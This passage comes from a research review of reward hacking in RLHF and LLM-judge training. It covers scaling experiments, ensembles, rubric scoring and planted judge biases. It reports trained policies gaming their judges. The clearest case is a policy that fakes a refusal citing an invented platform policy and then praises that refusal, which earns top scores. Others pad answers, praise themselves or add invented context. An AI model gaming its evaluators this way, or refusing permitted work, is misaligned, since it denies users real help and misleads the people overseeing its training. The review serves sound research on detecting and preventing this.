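Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter judge. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from the training. The gold scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same size for both. The larger policy moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of steps.

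The gap account predicts more drift when only the policy grows, so this result is mild evidence against it. The 12-million-parameter judge was already a hundred times smaller than the smaller policy, so making the mismatch five times larger may not change much. A second version of the test gave similar results and is more informative, because its 3-billion-parameter judge was larger than one policy and smaller than the other.

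As Gao and colleagues note, two sizes can't establish a trend. Their warning about policies able to manipulate a judge also applies here. More recent results are mixed. In Wang's loops, the larger policy fooled a strong judge sooner, measured by one threshold, but fooled another judge later, measured by a different threshold. In Raychev and colleagues' creative writing experiments, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked and declined earlier when trained by a reasoning judge.

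### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), gives each answer an implied score proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability before training. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to that of the other answer in each pair. The policy and the judge share the same weights, so enlarging the model enlarges both.

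In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ in how they penalise a wrong ranking. For each method and size, they tried seven settings of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. The reference measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

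Quality again rose and then fell as the KL distance grew, although there was no separate judge to exploit. With a loose constraint, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point, did worst and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and under IPO it did so little or not at all.

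Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from these data which of the two shapes is right.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of an answer's implied score its length alone could explain. Length explained much more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more at every size when the KL constraint was tight. They hypothesize that small models do worse because a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that fits the data. Longer answers often win in human preference data, so a small model learns to write at length. But a model corrected for length during training still overoptimized, possibly more than the uncorrected model, so length can't be the only cause.

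Another part of the explanation doesn't depend on size. Preference comparisons cover a tiny share of possible answers, and many different policies fit them equally well. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that writes each half the time reaches this minimum, but so does a policy that puts almost all its probability on C, which nobody rated. A larger model could still go wrong this way, although its pretraining might make it less likely to choose C.

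This experiment is a weaker guide to self-training loops than Gao's because the policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons and no judge scored its new answers. It does show that drift can shrink when policy and judge grow together, at least up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ranking accuracy also predicted quality poorly. Under DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied scores had almost no relation to the win rate. Under IPO the relation was weak, and it disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size.

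### How much the data limits the judge

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the judges. With fewer than about 2,000, judges of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all judges improved with more data, and larger judges generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger judges didn't need much less data to pass the threshold, and they note in a footnote that this contradicts some of their other internal findings. The contradiction concerns only the data threshold, not the policy-size comparison.

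They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may move, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

Their argument treats the answers as random draws whose quality follows a normal curve. The best of n such draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log n), where σ is the spread in quality. There are then two limits:

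- A policy that may move a distance K can do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, which gives an improvement of at most σ√(2K).
- A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers and contains no information about the rest. If a share p of those answers is relevant to a given question, the improvement can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of it, so the bound is tight up to that factor.

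The experiment testing the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions, which made 300,000 comparisons. The judges trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new questions. For the smallest judge, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the experiment hardly distinguishes it from the proposed law at that size. The fit was slightly worse when a third of the labels were wrong.

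The law implies that more comparisons always help, but by less and less. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent, and doubling the data again adds less than 3 per cent. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in data justifies about 2.3 nats of extra distance. That figure may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights a fixed pool of answers by their scores, without training any policy. Gao's results show that trained policies use KL distance quite differently.

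The law has no term for the judge's size because the data limit applies however a developer fits the judge. A larger judge could get closer to that limit but couldn't raise it. The law also fitted all three judge sizes, with separate constants for each. This doesn't contradict Gao's finding about β, since small judges may extract less from the same 90,000 comparisons.

The ceiling assumes that everything known about an answer's quality comes from the comparisons. This fits a tiny reward model better than a modern one, because a large pretrained model already contains a good deal of information about what makes an answer good. With no comparisons (M = 0), the bound allows no improvement, so it can't describe a chat model that judges from general knowledge. For such a judge, size may matter more than the law suggests, because larger models usually have more knowledge from pretraining.

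### Replacing the judge during training

Gao and colleagues also use their formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the judge as the policy changes. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge in each round. A single round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from replacing the judge is β × d × log k. In the invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, training against a single judge returns the policy to its starting quality at d = 7.39. Using four judges in turn over the same distance would give a gold score of 0.5 × 7.39 × log 4, or about 5.1, nearly four times the best score achievable with one judge. Large judges have a smaller β, so replacing them over the same distance gains less because there is less overoptimization to correct.

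The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the estimate to fail beyond some number of rounds, because the formula breaks down over very short distances. Replacing the judge also does not reduce the drift contained in α, which they attribute to random error in the judge's scores.

Wolf and colleagues later ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters and fresh labels from a gold model in each round. Replacing the judge helped a great deal. Beyond a KL distance of about 200, policies trained against the first judge fell below their starting quality, while those trained against later judges did not. But for most designs the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

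The most reliable design reset the policy to its starting weights each round and trained the new judge on all comparisons collected so far. Gao instead assumed that the policy continues from where it stopped. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue, it overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered. They trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, which was evidently too long, whereas Gao's estimate relies on short rounds. A developer with no gold model would have trouble knowing when a round had gone on long enough.

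If replacement mostly helps by adding comparisons, the gains should level off, as Aouad's law predicts, because four times as much data raises √(log M) only slightly. The law applies only loosely here, since it assumes that the choice of answers to compare doesn't depend on their quality, but each of Wolf's rounds compared answers from a policy that an earlier judge had already improved.

### Several reward models at once

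A cheaper alternative to one large judge is an ensemble, a group of judges whose scores the developer combines. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five in a setup like Gao's, with judges of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They compared three ways of combining the scores:

- the average;
- the lowest of the five;
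- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores.

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of judges, or penalising disagreement among them, prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. With 44-million-parameter judges, the ensemble improved final quality over a single judge by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and by about 75 per cent when a quarter of them were wrong. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single judge needed a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably hurt quality. The ensemble still helped when its members had 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy, so its benefit adds to that of using a larger judge.

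The five judges in each group started from the same pretrained model, so they are likely to share its errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuning each five times. The 25 judges at each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores often differed on answers that one of them had selected, most of all between judges from different pretraining runs. Groups of judges from different pretraining runs performed better than groups that differed only in fine-tuning, and both performed better than single judges.

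*Helping or Herding?* reports that all the groups of reward models still rewarded certain bad habits, because every member had learned to reward them. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. These are real examples of the shared errors expected from Zhou's argument about panels.

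Making the judges larger didn't remove their differences either. Eisenstein and colleagues had one judge pick the best of several answers, then had other judges rate its choice. Judges from other pretraining runs rated the chosen answers much lower than the judge that had picked them did, and this gap remained at every size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

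## Experiments with model judges on writing and other open-ended tasks

Short stories and medical advice have no answer key, so researchers who study self-training loops on such tasks follow Gao and colleagues in using a stronger model as the reference measure.

### What a stronger model can show

If the judge's scores rise while the stronger model's stay flat or fall, the policy has probably learned something that works on that judge in particular. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found something that misleads both models.

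A reference judge from another model family is less likely to share the training judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on judges that grade against a checklist, uses such a reference and does not interpret the size of the gap between the two judges' scores. That seems wise, since one judge may be stricter than the other from the start.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to check whether a judge had wrongly given credit. They counted the credit as wrong only when all three models refused it. They also compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions per field. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on the passes and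 the fails. Human graders agree with one another roughly as well on similar tasks.

But the weak judge in the same paper, which the policy went on to exploit badly, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science for agreement with experts on ordinary answers, close to the panel's scores. The experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and nobody compared the panel with human graders on answers from a policy trained against a judge.

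Drift in fiction is sometimes obvious to a reader. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists faults that training had to penalise as they appeared. By step 10, characters were exchanging contradictory lines that only sounded profound. By step 15, the text contained stray foreign characters and broken words mid-sentence.

### Larger judges and larger policies in creative writing

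Raychev and colleagues varied the size of both the policy and the judge. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and they trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. A policy then wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. The training program dropped pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. The policy trained on the remaining pairs with an online form of DPO, which uses new stories from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

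Training ran for about 460 steps. The researchers saved a set of stories every 10 steps and used the gold model's comparisons between sets to give each version of the policy an Elo rating. They tested eight of the possible size pairings, training a 4-billion-parameter policy under all five judges and using a 4-billion-parameter judge to train policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They ran each pairing once with a verdict-only judge and once with a judge that reasoned first.

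Increasing the judge's size improved the policy's results, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. When verdict-only judges trained the 4-billion-parameter policy, its five best versions had an average rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion judge. The 163-point gap between the first and last means that the gold model would prefer a story from the policy trained with the 14-billion judge about 72 per cent of the time. Results with reasoning judges also improved with size, but less steadily, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,488 against 1,437).

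Larger policies also did better under verdict-only judges. The 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge had the highest rating in the grid, 1,645, and peaked at step 450, close to the end. Under the gap account, this policy should have drifted the most of the four trained with a 4-billion judge.

Under reasoning judges, the larger policies peaked and began to decline sooner. The 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion policy at around step 320 and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. The 8-billion policy still reached the highest peak. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the 4-billion policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Raychev and colleagues think larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they don't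 claim to have shown it, and each curve comes from a single run.

Whether extra parameters helped more in the policy or in the judge depended on the kind of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total, an 8-billion policy and a 4-billion judge beat a 4-billion policy and an 8-billion judge by 1,645 to 1,513 when the judge gave only verdicts. With reasoning judges, the pair with the larger judge won by 1,488 to 1,402.

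A formula fitted to all 16 runs gives a gain of 136 points for each doubling in the size of a verdict-only judge and 176 for each doubling in the size of the policy. The formula has six adjustable constants for 16 data points, so it summarizes this grid but is probably a poor basis for predicting what a 100-billion-parameter judge would do.

### Two experiments that disagree about reasoning judges

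Raychev's reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but policies reached a higher peak rating with the verdict-only judges in seven of the eight pairings, all except the one with the smallest policy. The average gap over all eight was 126 points in favour of the verdict-only judges. In five pairings the 95 per cent interval for the gap was entirely above zero, but these intervals come from resampling the stored comparisons and don't measure how much a repeated run would vary. Policies also lost more after their peak with reasoning judges, an average of 130 points against 60 with verdict-only judges.

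Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This Liu is not the lead author of the 2025 survey.) Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. Judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to give the score directly. A second set, of up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning and score, then trained with reinforcement learning to score accurately. Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps.

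Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up with high scores from that judge and low scores from the gold model. A larger judge raised the peak in the gold score and delayed its fall, as in Gao's curves, but the score fell even with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

Under the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold model's score kept rising to the end of training, so by that measure there was no drift. Liu and colleagues then read the answers.

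One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 steps, a policy that had started as Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then wrote a line announcing the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up the text of the platform policy. The gold model gave this answer 9, the top mark. The researchers looked at 100 of this policy's answers and found the same approach in all of them. The gold scores had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then rose sharply, probably when the policies learned which answers scored well.

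Warning the gold model about the trick in its instructions didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing pairs of answers. There the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90 per cent of creative writing prompts, and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did less well.

The Llama policy found its trick against a 4-billion-parameter judge, but the trick also worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which are both much more capable than the policy. This is evidence against the idea that a large capability gap in the judge's favour is enough protection, though neither of the stronger judges was in the training loop.

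### What might explain the clash

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short stories | General instructions |
| Reference | 32-billion model that gives only a verdict | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length |
| How reasoning judges learned | Reinforcement learning on the verdict | Imitation of the reference's reasoning, then reinforcement learning on the score |
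| Judge's output | The better of two stories | Mostly a score from 0 to 9 |
| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | Reinforcement learning, up to 1,200 steps |
| Judges whose policies the reference rated higher | Verdict-only, in 7 of 8 pairings | Reasoning |

Differences in how the judges were trained explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, much as Raychev and colleagues did. Policies exploited those judges in much the same way as they exploited judges that didn't reason. This suggests that reasoning a judge learns only from getting verdicts right doesn't protect a loop very well.

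It is still unclear why the verdict-only judges did well in one experiment and badly in the other. The output format is an unlikely cause, because Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with 8-billion-parameter judges that compared pairs, and the reasoning judges did better again. The length of training could matter. Raychev's verdict-only runs might have collapsed later, but we can't tell from the step counts, because an optimization step in one setup isn't equivalent to a step in the other.

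The results might also be explained by how closely each judge resembles the reference, though neither experiment tested this. In both, the winning judges worked the way the reference did. Raychev's reference gives only verdicts, and verdict-only judges won, while Liu's reference gives reasoning, and the judges that had copied its reasoning won. A policy that learns to score well with such a judge may pick up habits that also score well with the reference, which then can't detect the drift. Liu's reference clearly failed this way on fake refusals.

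For Raychev's stories this is only a suspicion, though the paper raises a version of it. Fine-tuned judges may fall back on their original models' preferences when judging unfamiliar stories, and the gold model and the verdict-only judges may share such preferences. Raychev and colleagues suggest comparing the gold model with the model it was fine-tuned from, on human stories and on early and late stories from the policy.

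They also report some reasons to distrust the gold ratings:

- When a 4-billion policy trained under a verdict-only judge of the same size, 94 per cent of its stories at the peak opened with the same line. The gold model sees two stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't notice this.
- They asked a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the verdict-only side in 42, which is about what a coin would do. The split was 17 of 40 with 4-billion judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion ones.
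- All the models came from the Qwen3 family, including the 235-billion one, and no person rated the stories.

The seven-in-eight result has therefore been shown for only one reference model. The same doubt applies less strongly to the benefit of larger judges, because a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge may resemble a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 reference more than a small judge does.

### Test accuracy is a poor guide to training value

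Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test, but the most accurate judge may not train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 per cent, and used the saved versions to train policies. The version with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than the finished judge.

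The results for Liu's judges support the same point more strongly. The table shows their agreement with the reference on a fixed test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is given here out of 100.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's score for the policies by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning from reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Low |
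| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the reference | 89.3 | High |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with a grading checklist | 89.7 | Low |

The first two judges are nearly tied on the test, as are the last two, but in each pair the policies went in opposite directions, so the test couldn't predict what training would do. The table doesn't show which judge was actually better, because "high" here includes the fake refusals.

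Raychev and colleagues suggest this happens because a test gives every mistake equal weight, but some mistakes move the policy further than others. In DPO, a wrong label changes the update in proportion to how strongly that pair of stories affects the policy's weights. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push the policy in different directions. The judges that Raychev and colleagues used also affected which pairs were kept, because the program dropped those on which the two verdicts cancelled. The researchers didn't measure either effect.

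The initial test seems more useful on problems with right and wrong answers, since Wang found that judge hacking was less severe when the judge's AUC was higher. Experiments with rubrics show that a large difference in accuracy still matters on open-ended tasks.

### Scoring by rubric

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first two criteria, it earns 0.8. Some rubrics also include faults, and the answer earns those weights by avoiding them. Researchers hope that many small, concrete checks are harder to fudge than one broad, vague judgment.

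Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with rubrics. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The other, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92 per cent in both fields. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated the share of that credit, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate and regard it as a lower bound because it requires the panel to be unanimous.

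Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of the new credit the policy received was undeserved. The judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

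Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached a higher score and kept it.

The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the stronger one, but both made similar kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. Training didn't change those proportions. The judges accepted half of a two-part requirement, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

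Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, as expected, but the exploitation rate began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes, even though the largest policy was more than four times the size of the smallest. This fits the judge account better than the gap account, at least for a judge this weak.

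The weak judge's score never indicated that training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that did, without using the panel. They had the policy write answers after seeing the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing it. This likelihood rises as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main runs, it followed the panel's score closely and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

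A better judge doesn't correct a flawed rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy about one point higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

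The likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to things it should avoid or get right. It's much easier to list the facts a good answer mentions than all the ways an answer could be bloated or subtly wrong. So the policy's answers grew to 2.8 times their original length under the strong judge and 4.1 times under the weak one.

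I would discount the rubric-free verdicts a little, because those judges had instructions to mark down long lists that contained errors. Still, all three models leaned the same way. Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science.

### Planted biases and the timing of onset

In all these experiments the judge's flaws were unknown in advance, which makes it hard to say when the policy found one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. (This is not the Wang who ran the loops on grade-school maths.) One copy of a 27-billion-parameter model scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy checked for a particular feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had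 it. The policy, with 4 billion parameters, trained on the sum. The score without the bonus served as the reference, so the experiment could not detect any other biases in the 27-billion-parameter model.

The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Each was tested in one loop on general instructions and one on medical questions, making eight runs. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. Onset here means the step at which both the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers had passed set thresholds.

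| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, runs with lower ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, training reinforces the two together, and the feature becomes common before the bonus has had much effect. Six runs are too few to prove this, but changing the size of the bonus didn't change the order. In the two runs without exploitation,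 they think the feature was too rare for the policy to find in time, which would fit Lyu's idea of exposure.

Exploiting the bonus could leave a policy worse than it was before training. A policy trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench, while one trained without any planted bonus reached 47.4.

Once the policy had found a feature, its use usually spread quickly, except for the layout. When Wang and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter model to produce each feature, it managed the layout only 66 per cent of the time and the others at least 95 per cent. So a weak policy may be slow to exploit some flaws because it can't reliably write what the judge overrates. A more capable policy wouldn't have that handicap, though Wang and colleagues tested only one size.

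The onset of drift can also depend on luck. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 loops, covering four policies and four mixtures of training tasks, and only one of them drifted. In that loop, a 4-billion-parameter policy made no progress for about 400 steps on factual questions it hadn't trained on, and then its pass rate from GPT-4o rose suddenly. It had started adding headers, bullet points and invented sections of context. In a sample from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31 per cent of the policy's answers, although only 7 per cent contained the correct answer, which GPT-4o had been given. The three larger policies, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, never started doing this.

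## Experiments with frozen judges on mathematics and code

The judges in these experiments are frozen. Maths problems have answer keys and programs have tests, so researchers can measure drift directly instead of relying on a stronger model's judgments.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tested whether hacking depends on the judge's own quality (the judge account) or on its lead over the policy (the gap account). He trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths. Before training, they solved 33 and 61 per cent of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight judges had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The smaller policy trained under seven of them and the larger under five, making 12 pairings with two to four runs each.

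These judges produce a score, so Wang needed a cutoff for accepting an answer. For each pairing he chose the cutoff at which the judge accepted 80 per cent of right answers before training, and kept it fixed. His main measure, the fooled fraction, is the corrected rise in the false-positive rate described earlier. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47 per cent later. The rate rose 31 points out of a possible 84, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37.

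Onset is the step at which this fraction passes a threshold, and depth is the fraction's average over steps 101 to 150, after most of the curves had levelled off. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Onset (step, threshold 0.3) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
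| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. Across families, size was a poor predictor of depth, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The most resistant of the three came from the policy's own family, which is a little surprising if related models share their mistakes. It may have been the best at maths, but Wang didn't record how many problems the judges could solve themselves.

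Across all 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC before training, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Judges that were better at ranking the starting policy's answers therefore tended to hold up better, with lower depths. But the relationship is loose. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge had almost the same AUC but depths of 0.82 and 0.67.

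Even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers late in training, and the others accepted 76 to 99 per cent. Most of the accepted wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes. Of 220 that Wang classified, 127 followed a wrong plan, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. A filter for strange-looking text would have caught almost none of them.

### Two pairs that contradict the gap account

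Before running the relevant pairings, Wang chose two comparisons whose results could count against the gap account. In each, one judge has a larger lead over its policy than the other judge has over its own. The table gives the lead as Wang's log-odds gap.

| Comparison | Policy | Judge (all Qwen2.5) | Gap | Onset (step, threshold 0.5) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
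| First | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The policy fooled the judge with the larger lead 3.5 times sooner in the first comparison and about twice as soon in the second, and fooled it more deeply in both. If the gap determined how quickly the policy fooled a judge, the judge with the larger lead would have lasted at least as long as the other. The direction was the same at the lower threshold of 0.3, but the difference was smaller. The larger judge did better in both comparisons, as the judge account predicts.

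But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two accounts formally. Wang's gap is the judge's AUC on a log-odds scale minus a constant that depends on the policy, and there are only two policies. Judges paired with the same policy therefore rank in the same order by gap as by AUC, so only comparisons across policies can distinguish the two measures. Depth correlated more strongly with AUC than with the gap (−0.69 against −0.30), but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The correlations with onset were weaker, and neither was clearly different from zero.

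Policy size had a mixed effect. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 much sooner than the smaller one. But that threshold is just above the level where this judge's curve flattened, so small fluctuations determined whether a run crossed it, and only one of the smaller policy's four runs did. The two policies reached 0.3 at nearly the same time, at steps 45 and 49. Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took longer to reach 0.3 and ended up fooling the judge less (0.65 against 0.82), which is the opposite of what the gap account predicts.

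Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as their policies, but the gap account is most worrying when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang therefore added one pairing of a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy reached the 0.3 threshold at step 18 with a depth of 0.98, compared with step 17 and a depth of 0.97 under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. He saw no sign of a gap effect, but the policy had already fooled the larger judge so thoroughly that a weaker one could hardly have done worse. The small judge also came from a newer model generation and was weaker than the policy only in size.

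### True answers as the reward

Accuracy may have shown no detectable gain because 150 steps were too few for such small models to learn anything, whatever the reward. To test this, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), and the smaller one gained 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. The larger policy could therefore have improved in 150 steps with a better reward than the judges gave, while the smaller one might not have learned much in that time from any reward. There were only two runs per policy, so the difference between the policies is uncertain.

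In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers that the policy wrote during training rose early on, in one case from 51 to 74 per cent. The policy wrote these answers with random sampling, and training made its samples cluster around the answer it already considered most likely. A developer watching the run could easily have mistaken the rise for a sign that the judge was working. Wang tested this by having the larger policy answer held-out problems after 50 steps under the 3-billion judge, first with random sampling and then by always taking the most likely next word. Accuracy had risen by 23 points with random sampling but by only 3.5 points with the other method, which is within the margin of error. The same early rise appeared when the reward came from the answer key, so it isn't a sign of judge hacking either.

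Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, did most of the work on this study. They wrote the code, launched the runs, computed the statistics and wrote the paper, while Wang proposed the questions, designed each stage and checked the figures. Claude wrote a plan for each stage from Wang's design, Wang reviewed it before the runs, and the paper lists the departures from these plans. Some measures, including depth, were added after the first results came in. Claude agents also did much of the checking, and an agent may miss the same mistakes twice, so a rerun by another group would be useful.

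### A judge that falls behind its policy

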